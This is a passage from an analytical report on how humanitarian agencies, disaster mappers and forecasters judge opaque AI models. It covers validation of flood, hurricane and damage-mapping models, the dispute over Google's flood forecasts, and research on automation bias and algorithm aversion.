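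Several researchers in the survey feared losing this kind of understanding. One worried about "not being able to link patterns to processes/mechanisms in ecology", and another about not being able to interpret results properly. A conservation expert with more than ten years' experience feared that people would be tempted to skip checks with experts, data and affected groups if outputs were quick and easy to get. Explaining individual predictions would only partly address that concern, because it is about how institutions behave once a model is convenient.

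The problem is particularly serious for models trained on records of violence. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *When early warning is built on uncertain data* points out that places with good reporting networks can look more violent than remote places where attacks go unrecorded. A model trained on such records may learn to predict where people report violence rather than where it happens. Testing it against more records from the same source would not expose the mistake, because the test data have the same gaps. An analyst would need to know how the records were compiled and whether the developer had corrected for uneven reporting.

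Secrecy about training data makes a model harder to test. A researcher who had used AlphaEarth's embeddings told Young and colleagues that it was difficult to find good reference data that did not come from remote sensing, and that remote sensing data might already have been used to train the model. If it had, a test could overstate the model's accuracy. Google could resolve this by publishing a list of the model's training data.

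### Models that a supplier can change

Users who cannot run a model themselves depend on its supplier to keep it available and to tell them when it changes. AlphaEarth, for example, requires an internet connection and Google's continued support. Young and colleagues warn that a supplier could invalidate a multi-year study by withdrawing or reorganising the model the study relies on. Of the 63 models they assessed in detail, only seven came with a public commitment to a stable service.

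An update can do harm even if it improves the model. If a supplier updates a flood model that agencies use for anticipatory action, and the new version gives slightly higher probabilities, the same weather could lead agencies to release money that they would not have released a month earlier. Agencies would need to know about the update to reset the trigger, but they can demand notice of changes only if they pay for the service.

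An open licence offers some protection, because an agency can keep its own copy of the version it tested. Nearly all of the 63 models had an open licence, but only one was in a permanent archive with its code and training data or a recipe for rebuilding them. Agencies also need staff who can run the copy. Mandefro found that outside partners enabled humanitarian projects to deploy AI, but that organisations short of technical skill then risked depending on those partners. Open-source tools needed continuing coordination, documentation and support to be useful beyond a single project.

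### What 89 geospatial models offer their users

Young and colleagues' study is the most detailed account of how far developers of geospatial models meet these needs. It began with a pilot survey at an international conservation monitoring centre. The 11 respondents worked in ecology, conservation, earth science and agriculture, and most used geospatial data at least weekly.

The survey asked what would matter most for trusting AI outputs in a scientific publication or policy recommendation. Of the ten people who answered, five chose a clear display of where the model is confident and where it is uncertain, while only one chose explanations of the model's reasoning. Three chose high accuracy on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and one chose agreement with expert knowledge.

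They also relied on their own checks. Ten of the 11 compared outputs by eye with high-resolution images, nine compared them with field data, and nine judged whether the patterns made ecological or geographical sense. Eight consulted published benchmark results. They still rated the importance of benchmarks at 6.0 out of 7 on average, slightly below open-source availability at 6.3.

Young and colleagues then drew up seven dimensions on which to rate models: access, ways of interacting with the model, trust and transparency, support, permanence, languages and offline use. They took 89 models from four earlier surveys of the field. Two raters examined each model's paper, code, documentation and any public interface between October 2025 and January 2026.

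Both raters independently scored the same 20 models and agreed on 93% of 244 ratings. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.92 for the yes-or-no items. It was 0.56 for the exact level of access, although the raters' answers were never far apart. They then clarified the boundary that had caused most of the disagreement and divided the other 69 models between them, so only one person rated each of those.

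Developers had not released the trained weights, the numerical settings a model learns in training, for 26 of the 89 models. Anyone wanting to use one of these 26 would have to retrain it, often on terabytes of satellite images. The raters therefore scored only the other 63 for trust and transparency.

| Feature | What a model needed to qualify | Models with it, out of 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Replicable benchmarks | Code and data for repeating the main published tests | 61 |
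| Explanations | Documented, built-in tools for explaining outputs | 1 |
| Uncertainty estimates | Documented, working code that gives the uncertainty of each prediction or pixel | 0 |
| Interactive validation | An interface or documented code for comparing outputs visually with ground observations or base maps | 2 |

Prithvi is an open model from IBM and NASA with tutorials and an active forum, but the only trust feature it offered was replicable benchmarks. The same was true of AlphaEarth, which shows that people can repeat a model's tests without being able to inspect the model. Access improved among models released in 2025, but trust features did not.

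The raters counted only documented features, so a model with an undocumented way of estimating uncertainty would have scored zero for uncertainty estimates. An agency could also add these estimates at a later step, in the smaller model that turns a foundation model's embeddings into a flood map, for instance by training several versions and seeing where they disagree. Young and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear at which step developers should estimate uncertainty, but argue that the complete absence of established methods suggests this has not been a priority. The ratings are also about a year old, and the field is changing quickly.

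Young and colleagues call the survey exploratory, and it is too small to support firm claims about what users want. Five of the ten respondents chose uncertainty maps and three chose benchmarks, so one person switching from maps to benchmarks would have produced a tie. Even if the respondents had been a random sample of a large population, the share of that population favouring uncertainty maps could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. They also all came from one conservation centre, and relief officers with a few hours to decide may want something else.

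The study also has a conflict of interest, because Young and Keshav, its first and last authors, helped to build Tessera, one of the models it rated. Tessera was one of two models with interactive validation and the only one to support all five of the study's advanced ways of interacting with a model. The conflict does not explain the poor results across the field, since Tessera also lacked uncertainty estimates. A larger gap is that the ratings describe what developers release, not whether anyone turned a model down because of what was missing.

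### Opacity and humanitarian principles

Aid organisations have a reason for caution that most other users of models do not share, because an opaque model may lead them to unknowingly breach the four principles they commit themselves to. These are humanity (protecting life, health and dignity), impartiality (helping according to need alone), neutrality (taking no side in a conflict) and independence (keeping aid decisions free of political and economic interests).

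The need to be impartial is the clearest reason to turn down a model that cannot be inspected. A system that ranks displaced communities for aid may put the wrong one first if its data come mainly from places that aid workers have visited before. If the local team cannot find out why, it cannot correct the ranking or justify it to the people who received less, and their anger may fuel further conflict. Publishing the code would not help a small local charity that has nobody to read it.

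The other principles are at risk mainly when an outside company runs the system. An agency that cannot see where its data go cannot be sure they won't reach an army or police force, which would endanger its neutrality. The agency also loses some independence if the company's undisclosed choices determine who counts as vulnerable. In 2019 the World Food Programme drew criticism for a $45 million partnership with Palantir, a data company known for its work in intelligence and immigration enforcement. The principle of humanity is at risk when developers refine an untested model on people in crisis, who may have no way to opt out, appeal or obtain redress.

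The principles are also hard to turn into calculations. Humanitarian experts value the principles' vagueness because it lets staff apply them to unforeseen situations. A model that ranks households must in effect use an exact weighting of, say, a sick child against a destroyed home. If the model is opaque, people outside the development team may not know that weighting, and the developers may never have chosen it.

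Some people reply that human decisions are opaque too. Aid agencies have long struggled to show how the information they gather affects what they do, and an experienced officer may be unable to explain a hunch. But a supervisor can question the officer, and one officer's bias affects fewer people than bias in a model that an agency uses in every country. Others object that explanations may matter less than results. The philosopher Alex John London argues this about medicine, where doctors use some treatments even though nobody fully understands why they work.

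Scott Robbins, also a philosopher, argues that the need for an explanation should depend on the decision rather than the technology. On this view, a translation tool needs no explanation when it translates a newsletter, but an asylum decision that relies on its output does. This is sensible advice for an agency that controls how its staff use a tool, but it is less helpful to a developer, who cannot foresee every use. The argument from principles is strongest for models that rank people or communities, and most of the harms it describes are hypothetical rather than documented. It gives agencies a reason to refuse opaque models, but it cannot show how often they refuse for that reason.

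### Are other barriers more important?

Opacity does not seem to be the main obstacle for individuals. *How are humanitarians using AI in 2025* (Humanitarian Leadership Academy and Data Friendly Space, 2025) reported that 93% of its respondents had used AI tools. Most of these tools were commercial chatbots, which few respondents could inspect. *How are humanitarians using AI in 2026* (Humanitarian Leadership Academy) reported that 30% were using custom-built AI agents by January 2026. Both samples favoured enthusiasts, but even enthusiasts might have hesitated if inspection mattered greatly to them. Opacity may matter more when an organisation must make a decision in its own name, because an individual can correct a bad draft before anyone else sees it. Only 9% of respondents reported that AI was widely integrated in their organisation, though a lack of money or skills could also explain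 that.

Disaster agencies have also adopted geospatial models with few trust features. UN-SPIDER's *Mapping Disaster Resilience* reports that all of the network's regional support offices now run at least one deep-learning system. It also reports that freely downloadable models such as Prithvi and donated cloud computing have made such work affordable in low-income states. It lists unequal access to data, scarce computing power and model drift (the decline in a model's accuracy as conditions change) among the remaining obstacles.

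NASA Lifelines, a project that brings earth scientists and humanitarians together, studied geospatial AI in humanitarian work. It found a persistent gap between what is scientifically possible and what agencies can use, and concluded that mainly non-technical factors hold back adoption. Researchers concentrate on accuracy and rigorous methods, while humanitarians need tools that work offline, communicate uncertainty clearly, fit existing workflows and earn trust through transparency and field validation. Even a transparent tool would be useless to a field team if it needed a fast internet connection that the team didn't have.

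Many users have trouble with data before they reach a model. Young and colleagues' respondents rated downloading large datasets as their hardest task, at 4.7 on a seven-point scale, followed by navigating data portals at 4.6. Four of the 11 said preparing their own data would most hinder them from customising an AI model, while three chose training time and one chose computing cost. DataKind's *From Complexity to Capability* reports that disaster managers at sessions in Bangkok also raised data problems repeatedly. According to the World Bank's *Obstacles derived from interviews*, government data often came in formats that suited the country but not the agencies trying to use them. Missing documentation causes some of this work. A column of undefined codes takes time to decipher and leaves users unsure what a model has learned from it.

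Poor internet access is a barrier mainly for models that run on a supplier's servers. Young and colleagues found that 61 of the 63 models could work offline, but only because users can download them. None had features for fieldwork, such as storing a region's embeddings in advance and uploading new observations later. Running such a model from scratch also takes more computing power than a field office is likely to have.

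The effect of funding is harder to judge, because shrinking budgets leave less money for data engineers but make automation more attractive. Staff turnover probably adds to the problem, since an institution can lose knowledge of a model's weak points when the person who found them leaves, but there is little evidence on how often turnover stops a project.

In a war, people may refuse AI for safety reasons. *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (2026) surveyed 89 members of Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, volunteer groups that deliver aid under direct threat, and interviewed 15. Safety concerns affected whether they could use generative AI and what information they could give it. Explaining how the model produces its answers would not remove that danger, but reliable information about who can see what users type might reduce it.

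The best-supported rival explanation is that the models fit poorly with existing work. Ali and colleagues concluded that adoption depended less on technical capability than on how well a system suited an organisation's constraints. Adoption went furthest where data were well structured, procedures were standard and risks were low. It remained limited where knowledge was contested or mistakes would directly affect vulnerable people. Officials also have the most to justify in those settings, so interviews cannot easily separate poor fit from difficulty justifying decisions. One humanitarian participant considered current AI unsuitable because the work involved little data, rapid change and political sensitivity. A more transparent model might have eased the political problem, but the lack of data would have remained.

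## Can a good track record earn trust in an opaque model?

An official who cannot follow how a model works can still check how often it has been right. Hurricane forecasters in the United States have begun to use a Google model on roughly that basis. James Franklin, formerly of the US National Hurricane Center, explained in a report by Michigan Public (2025) that such models find patterns in historical records that are too subtle for a person to extract. People cannot check those patterns one by one, but they can compare a storm's forecast path with the path it took. How much trust the comparison justifies depends on what counted as a success and on whether the next event will resemble the earlier ones.

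### How people validate a model

Validation means comparing a model's outputs with what happened, and it usually starts with past events. Developers train the model on some years and test it on others, because a model trained on data from a flood may reproduce that flood without being able to predict the next one. In *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, Cohen, Amira and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Google's river model one year at a time. To test it on 2020, they removed 2019 and 2021 from the training data as well as 2020, because the model uses the year of weather before each forecast and the training and test periods would otherwise overlap.

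A model that does well on past events may still fail in a new place, so Cohen and colleagues also withheld the measurements from entire rivers during training. They scored the results with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always predicting the river's average flow. When the training data included a river's own measurements, the median score for the current day was 0.83. Withholding them typically lowered the score by 0.12. For forecasts seven days ahead, the median was 0.64 with local measurements and 0.48 without. An agency working on unmeasured rivers should judge the model by the lower scores.

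Even a test on unseen rivers can be too easy, because if developers withhold rivers at random, many will have a close neighbour in the training data. Oliver Konold and Karsten Schulz, hydrologists in Vienna, raised this concern about the first version of Google's model in the public review of *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*.

The reference data may not measure quite the same thing as the model. *Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits* (2026) describes a test of the open model Prithvi on 19 floods outside its training data, and attributes much of the apparent error to a difference in definitions, since a permanent lake is surface water but not a flood.

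An institution can next run the model alongside its existing method without acting on the results. This shows what it would gain by switching and whether the output arrives on time, which tests on old data cannot show. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, note that some AI models reached the National Hurricane Center's forecasters too late for routine use in 2025.

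Checking a damage map also requires somebody to visit the buildings. UNOSAT's *Building Damage Assessment in Black River Village, Saint Elizabeth Parish* marks about 314 destroyed and 1,183 damaged buildings, based on a satellite image taken the day after Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica. UNOSAT labelled the map preliminary and asked for feedback from the ground. That feedback is most useful if it includes buildings the map shows as intact.

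A model's track record may no longer apply after an update. Google's second flood model has a different design from the first, uses new weather inputs and was trained on data from 15,923 river gauges instead of 5,680. A referee pointed out that some rivers may have had a gauge in the second model's training data but not in the first's, so part of the second model's improvement would come from local measurements. Average scores can also rise while warnings get worse. Adding forecasts from GraphCast, an AI weather model, made the predicted flows rise and fall more in step with the real ones but vary less, and a model whose flows vary too little may underestimate flood peaks. Users therefore need someone to repeat the tests on each new version and report the results for large floods separately.

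### The UN's damage maps

The UN Satellite Centre's damage-mapping system has been through several of these steps. Analysts first compared its results with fully manual assessments of nine past disasters, including floods in Rwanda and a volcanic eruption in Tonga. Bromley and colleagues report that the system let the team cover seven times the area and produce first findings in a sixth of the time. However, it needed a large, balanced sample of damaged and undamaged buildings to reach an accuracy of 0.75 or more on individual buildings.

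The system has been in use since late 2025. By the time of UN Global Pulse's report, it had served 11 emergency mapping requests in nine countries, for events including earthquakes, floods, cyclones and complex emergencies. After Melissa, analysts compared the system's assessments with manual ones and found similarity scores of 0.84 to 0.94, including 0.91 for Saint Elizabeth Parish. UN Global Pulse calls the measure r² and considers scores above 0.8 high enough for operational use.

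In statistics, r usually means the correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Suppose analysts divide a parish into squares and count the damaged buildings in each. If x is the analysts' count for a square, y is the model's count, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all squares, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Now suppose the model finds exactly half the damaged buildings in every square.

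| Square | Analysts' count | Model's count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 |
| B | 20 | 10 |
| C | 40 | 20 |
| D | 80 | 40 |
| Total | 150 | 75 |

Halving every y halves the top of the fraction. It also divides the second sum under the square root by four, which halves the bottom. The two effects cancel, so r and r² are both 1. A coordinator who used this map would send the first crews to the right square, but anyone who estimated debris from it would order about half the trucks needed.

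UN Global Pulse does not give its formula. It describes correlating the two datasets, which suggests a squared correlation. It also states that a score of 1 means the datasets are identical, which fits a different measure better. This is the coefficient of determination, often written R², which subtracts from 1 the squared errors divided by the variation in the analysts' counts:

R² = 1 − Σ(x − y)² ÷ Σ(x − x̄)²

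The halved map would get 1 − 2,125 ÷ 2,875, or about 0.26. Scores of 0.84 to 0.94 would therefore rule out a large undercount under this formula but not the other. Publishing each map's total number of damaged buildings would remove most of the doubt.

Other errors could remain even if the totals matched. If the scores compare the density of damage in each area, as UN Global Pulse's maps of Saint Elizabeth suggest, a false alarm on one house can cancel out a missed house nearby. This hardly matters for sending trucks to a district, but it matters a great deal for giving repair money to households. A user would need to know what share of the severely damaged buildings the model missed and what share of the buildings it marked were sound. Those figures should be separate for concrete and timber houses, for towns and countryside, and for each type of disaster. The comparison also allowed for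 the model's difficulty with lighter damage, so the scores don't show how well it performs on lightly damaged houses.

The manual maps are also an imperfect standard, because analysts made them from satellite images too. A flood can ruin the inside of a house and leave the roof intact, and both the manual map and the model's map would miss the damage. A random sample of field visits would catch such errors. It would also help to know whether the scores describe the model's raw output or a version that analysts had corrected, since only scores for the raw output show what the model can do without them.

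A model's marks also become less reliable where damage is rare. *Government Completes First-Ever National High-Resolution Housing Damage Assessment After Hurricane Melissa* (Jamaica's Ministry of Economic Growth and Job Creation, 2025) describes a satellite-based assessment of more than 428,000 buildings. About 116,000 of them, or 27%, had severe damage (*Over 116,000 buildings severely damaged by Hurricane Melissa*, Jamaica Observer, 2025). Nine days later, officials had assessed 960,000 buildings and put the number with major to severe damage at about 146,000, or 15% (*About 146,000 buildings sustained major damage from Hurricane Melissa*, Jamaica Gleaner, 2025). If both counts defined severe damage the same way, only about 6% of the additional buildings had it.

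Suppose a model finds 90% of severely damaged buildings and wrongly marks 10% of the others. About 77% of its marks would be right among the first 428,000 buildings, but only about 35% among the additional ones, although the model had not changed. A good score from the worst-hit parishes is therefore weak evidence of how far to trust individual marks elsewhere on the island.

### How hurricane forecasters came to use Google's model

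Hurricane forecasters find out much sooner whether a model was right. Every six hours, the National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm up to five days ahead. After the season, it compares each forecast with a reconstruction of the storm's actual path and strength. In 2025 it issued 240 forecasts for the Atlantic and 298 for the eastern Pacific.

The centre also checks whether a season was simply easy to forecast. It compares each method with a simple baseline that knows only how past storms behaved and how the present one is moving:

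skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

A forecast with half the baseline's error has a skill of 50%. The official Atlantic track forecasts for 2025 had a skill of 52% at 12 hours and 72% at 48 hours. When Cangialosi and colleagues compare models, they include only cases where every model produced a forecast, so that no model can look better by missing the hardest storms.

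The centre used AI models in its live operations for the first time in 2025. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that the centre and its partners tested the tools before using any of them for operational decisions, and that forecasters began to use them as guidance during the season as they gained experience. Google's engineers had worked closely with the centre's scientists while developing their model, according to Michigan Public. The forecasters still relied on the model without being able to follow its reasoning.

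The table compares the average forecast from Google's model with the official forecasts and the other models.

| Region, 2025 | Storm track | Storm intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | Slightly better than the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours | Worse than the official forecast at 12 and 96 hours, about equal at other times |
| Eastern Pacific | Better than the official forecast from 48 to 120 hours | Best single model from 12 to 48 hours, but specialised hurricane models did better further ahead |

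Official track forecasts in the Atlantic were off by an average of 20 nautical miles at 12 hours and 162 at five days. heise online's *AI beats meteorologists* gives a preliminary five-day error of 165 nautical miles for Google's model and about 360 for the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main US weather model. The headline overstates the difference between AI and the forecasters at five days, since 162 and 165 are practically equal. The two figures also cover different sets of forecasts, because Google's model was not available for the first two storms. The official intensity error at 48 hours averaged 13.7 knots, and Google's model was about as skilful.

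The GFS works from the equations that govern the atmosphere, so experts understand it far better than they understand Google's model. But that understanding did not make its forecasts accurate, and it did especially badly on Melissa. Its five-day forecasts missed the storm's position by more than 500 miles on average and kept predicting a turn out to sea that never came, Gizmodo reported.

Google's model kept its lead the following year. In figures Franklin compiled up to 6 September 2026, it had the lowest track errors of any publicly available model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that it also beat the centre's forecasters. A second good season with different storms makes luck a less likely explanation.

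Forecasters need to know more than a model's track errors. The most dangerous storms are often those that strengthen by 30 knots or more within a day. The Atlantic had 23 such episodes in 2025, which helped push the official intensity errors above their five-year average. Between 2023 and 2025, the official forecasts caught more cases of rapid strengthening than the models in the comparison, although forecasters had Google's model for only the last of those seasons. Planners also need forecasts that don't shift sharply every six hours. A model with a low average error could still change its forecast too often for anyone to plan an evacuation.

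The forecasters also never had to depend on Google's model alone, because they could compare the storm track it predicted with other models' tracks and with measurements from aircraft flying into the storm. A good record was enough for them to use the model as one source among several, which requires less trust than letting it issue warnings by itself.

### The dispute over Google's flood forecasts

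Google now publishes flood forecasts for more than 80 countries, reaching people who may have no other source to compare them with. Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, reported that Google's model could reliably predict extreme floods, including on rivers without gauges. Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, rescored the model at 5,065 gauges and concluded that the evidence did not justify using it for warnings. They could rescore it because Google had released the model's predictions and the evaluation code. Neither side is neutral, since Google built the model and two of Li's co-authors work for Canadian provincial flood services.

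Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a successful forecast. Hydrologists describe a flood by its return period, so a ten-year flood is a flow that a river reaches once in ten years on average. Suppose a river's ten-year flow is 1,000 cubic metres per second, but the model tends to underestimate flows, so its own ten-year flow is only 700. Nearing and colleagues counted a success if the model passed 700 and the river passed 1,000 within two days of each other. Li and colleagues counted one only if both passed 1,000 on the same day.

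Google's threshold makes good practical sense if a given level on the model's scale reliably corresponds to one in the river. A flood service can then set its alarm at 700 on the model's scale to match 1,000 in the river, and the model's bias does no harm. Li and colleagues accept that such thresholds are sometimes legitimate, but object that the method hides errors in the predicted size of a flood. Officials need to know the size when they decide whom to evacuate. The method can also penalise a nearly perfect forecast. If the model's threshold is 900, the river's is 1,000 and both peak at 950, Google's method records a false alarm.

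The better threshold depends on what the forecast is for. An agency that releases cash when a forecast crosses a trigger should test that trigger, on whatever scale the agency uses. An engineer who needs to know whether water will top a wall should compare the predicted flow with the actual flow. *RiverFormer* (2026), a paper on another river model, uses observed thresholds so that models have to predict how severe the peak will be.

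Both timing rules are open to objection. Li and colleagues examined forecasts for the current day, and a flood alert that comes two days after the flood is useless. But their same-day rule is very strict, because it counts a prediction that is one day early as both a false alarm and a missed flood, even though people would have had time to leave. A one-day margin would be a sensible compromise.

The effect of the timing rule is large. Li and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of warnings that were right) and recall (the share of floods that the model caught):

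F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For five-year floods, the median F1 score fell from about 0.42 to below 0.20 when predicted and observed floods had to fall on the same day, even with Google's thresholds. *Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits* repeats these figures but attributes the fall to the change of threshold. An official who read only that paper would misunderstand what the model gets wrong.

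Li and colleagues also pooled the results from all gauges to examine rarer floods. The table gives their figures for the current day under both sets of rules.

| Flood size | Floods missed, Google's rules | Wrong warnings, Google's rules | Floods missed, stricter rules | Wrong warnings, stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 66% | 68% | 94% | 93% |
| 50-year | 79% | 79% | 95% | 98% |
| 100-year | 86% | 83% | 94% | 99% |

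The critics' main claim, that error rates exceed 90%, comes from the stricter rules. The results under Google's own rules are harder to dismiss. The model missed about two-thirds of ten-year floods and a larger share of bigger floods. The figures for 100-year floods are less certain, because only about 260 of the 5,065 gauges had recorded one. Nearing and colleagues had reported results only for floods with return periods of up to ten years. One defence of that choice is that aid plans usually trigger at lower levels, but Li and colleagues point out that Zambia's plan uses a 20-year threshold.

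Both sides agree that Google's model is better than GloFAS, the European-run global flood system with which Nearing and colleagues compared it. In Li and colleagues' analysis, it remained better under both kinds of threshold. But Li and colleagues reply that GloFAS is a weak standard, because many countries use local models that often do better. This objection is strong where a local model exists. An agency without one has to choose between Google's model, GloFAS and no forecast, so the advantage over GloFAS is some reason to use Google's model.

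An average over thousands of rivers doesn't show which model an agency should use on its own river. *AIFL* (2026) found that Google's model did better than a simpler one at 57% of 1,218 gauges and worse at 43%. National services can now make such comparisons themselves using Google's hydrology code, whose release Nearing and Cohen announced in *The next chapter in flood resilience*.

Nearing and colleagues published a comment on the criticism in 2026, and the dispute has attracted attention in other fields. In *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning*, Machefer, Ronco and colleagues (2026) cite both papers and treat the debate as a warning of what can happen when early-warning systems lack continuous oversight, reproducible results and expert advice.

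The second version of Google's model has not resolved the argument, because the scores published so far show that it predicts river flow better than the first, but not whether it misses fewer floods. Cohen and colleagues report that, on rivers with local training data, its forecasts six days ahead are about as good as the first version's estimates for the current day. On rivers without such data, the gain is one day. These scores cover flow on all days rather than floods specifically. Both referees, as well as Konold and Schulz, asked for results on flood peaks or an acknowledgement that these were missing. Cohen and colleagues have released the model's runs, so people outside Google could calculate such results.

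On present evidence, an agency without a local forecast has reason to use Google's model for moderate floods if a false alarm would do little harm. Relying on the model alone to order an evacuation before a 50-year flood would be hard to defend. Human forecasters may still improve forecasts in such cases. Eos describes research in which machine-learning models could not outperform forecasts overseen by people, especially for extreme floods many days ahead.

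### When a record can stand in for understanding

A track record is most informative when the event happens often. Even if the UN's damage model had done well in all 11 of its activations, that record could not rule out a failure rate of 24%, because a model that fails that often still has about a one-in-20 chance of 11 successes in a row. Hurricane forecasters have hundreds of forecasts to judge by, but forecasts for the same storm tend to go wrong together, and the Atlantic had only 13 storms in 2025. Data on the largest floods are especially scarce. A gauge with 40 years of data has only about a one-in-three chance of having measured a 100-year flood. Researchers can pool data from gauges around the world, as Li and colleagues did, but the result then doesn't describe any particular river.

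Food-crisis forecasts are also hard to judge when crises are rare. Machefer and colleagues tested models that predict crises three to nine months ahead in up to 80 countries. They scored how well each model ranked places in crisis above the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score for Afghanistan was 0.963 under one system for classifying hunger, but that system rated the country's districts as in crisis 90.7% of the time, so a random ranking would have scored about 0.907. The models did worst where crises were uncommon. In tests without earlier hunger classifications, none of them satisfactorily predicted full emergencies or places about to enter crisis, which are the cases where an early warning would be most useful.

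Quick feedback also makes a record more useful. A hurricane forecaster knows within five days whether a predicted track was right. A food-crisis forecaster waits months, and by then aid may have prevented the predicted crisis. Field teams could check a damage map within weeks, but only if somebody pays them to visit houses after the emergency has passed.

The record also has to come from conditions like the present ones. A new dam, a new satellite or an unfamiliar style of building can make past success a poor guide, and so can an update to the model. The hurricane forecasters had an advantage here too, because they could see each season whether the model still worked.

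Where disasters are rare, knowing how a model works can reveal weaknesses that its track record cannot. Google's flood models are long short-term memory networks. Konold and Schulz cite research showing that the structure of these networks can cap the flows they predict, sometimes below the highest flow in their training data. A model could forecast ordinary floods well for years without anyone noticing the cap. An engineer who knew the design could check for it before the river rose that high.

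## When do professionals follow a model too readily, or too little?

A good track record can make a model's next error harder to catch. After a flood model has been right fifty times, checking the next forecast seems a waste of time. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, cite earlier research in which users often stopped examining outputs once they considered a system highly reliable. This tendency is called automation bias. People also make the opposite mistake of abandoning a model that does better than they do, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

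### Why people accept wrong outputs

A relief officer makes an error of commission by sending a crew to an intact house because the map marks it as collapsed, and an error of omission by overlooking a collapsed house because the map doesn't mark it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found both kinds of error among people monitoring instruments in a simulated flight. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse than those with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

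Professionals follow a model too readily partly because people tend to avoid mental work when something else will do it for them, especially when they are busy. Romeo and Conti report that people are more likely to trust an output unduly when it is harder to verify. This is a particular problem for damage maps and document summaries, because checking them means going back to the images or the original reports.

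People may also defer to an output because it looks authoritative. A risk score of 17 out of 20 looks like a measurement, even if the data behind it are thin. The first answer a person sees can also act as an anchor. Someone who reads that a district has 4,000 damaged homes and then looks for reasons to change the figure will usually end up closer to 4,000 than someone who makes an estimate without seeing it.

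Fear of blame can keep officials from adopting an opaque model. Once their agency has approved one, the same fear pushes them to follow it, because an officer who overrides the model bears the consequences alone. Few experiments have measured this fear directly, so it is a less well-supported explanation for why people follow models than the explanation that they do so to save effort.

### Why people reject right outputs

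In the classic experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), participants chose whether to stake a bonus on an algorithm's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

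People also reject models because they want control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by the same three researchers, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. An agency could therefore let forecasters adjust a model's estimate within a narrow range. Their changes might make some forecasts a little worse, but that would do less harm than having them ignore the model.

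People may also reject an output because they have information that the model lacks. A field officer who has heard that a bridge collapsed this morning should overrule a route planner that uses last week's map. This is good judgement rather than aversion, but both would look the same in a count of overrides.

People do not always rely on a system less after seeing it make an error. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a synthesis of earlier studies, concludes that people's reliance on a system does not consistently fall when they report trusting it less. An agency therefore can't count on a publicised failure to make its staff more careful.

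### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

Some of the best evidence on whether professionals notice a model's errors comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports that a child may be in danger, hotline workers there decide whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from the county's records on the family. The county investigates the highest-scoring reports by default, and a worker who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval.

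For a time, the fault caused the system to miscalculate some of the model's inputs, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval.

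The workers were deciding about real children, so this is stronger evidence than most experiments provide. They also had information that could expose a bad score, because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history. But a "wrong" score here means one that differed from the model's intended output. A correctly calculated score can still misjudge a family, and the study cannot show how well workers catch that kind of error, which is the more common worry.

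*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examines four years of decisions that workers made with the help of an algorithm. The gap between the shares of Black and white children the county investigated was 9 percentage points, and it would have been 20 if the county had followed the algorithm alone. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for what the algorithm leaves out. The smaller gap doesn't prove that workers made better decisions about individual children, and the study's results on accuracy were less clear.

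### Judges who override risk assessments

Judges also see each case for themselves, but most seem to gain little from it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. To evaluate these decisions, they developed a statistical method for estimating what detained defendants would have done if released, which nobody can observe.

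They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed it in both accuracy and fairness. These judges appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events. A court that banned overrides would prevent its best judges from improving on the algorithm, but letting every judge override it would lead to worse decisions by the rest.

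Professionals sometimes override a model to serve a goal other than accurate prediction. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia judges, who receive a risk score when sentencing people for certain felonies. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, but the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less culpable.

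An evaluator who looked only at the score would count this leniency as under-reliance, although the judges may have fully understood the risk. Aid agencies can expect similar cases. For example, a coordinator may send food to the district with the second-highest predicted need because no other agency can reach it. An evaluator could not judge that decision without knowing what the coordinator was trying to achieve.

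### Advice that fits what people already believe

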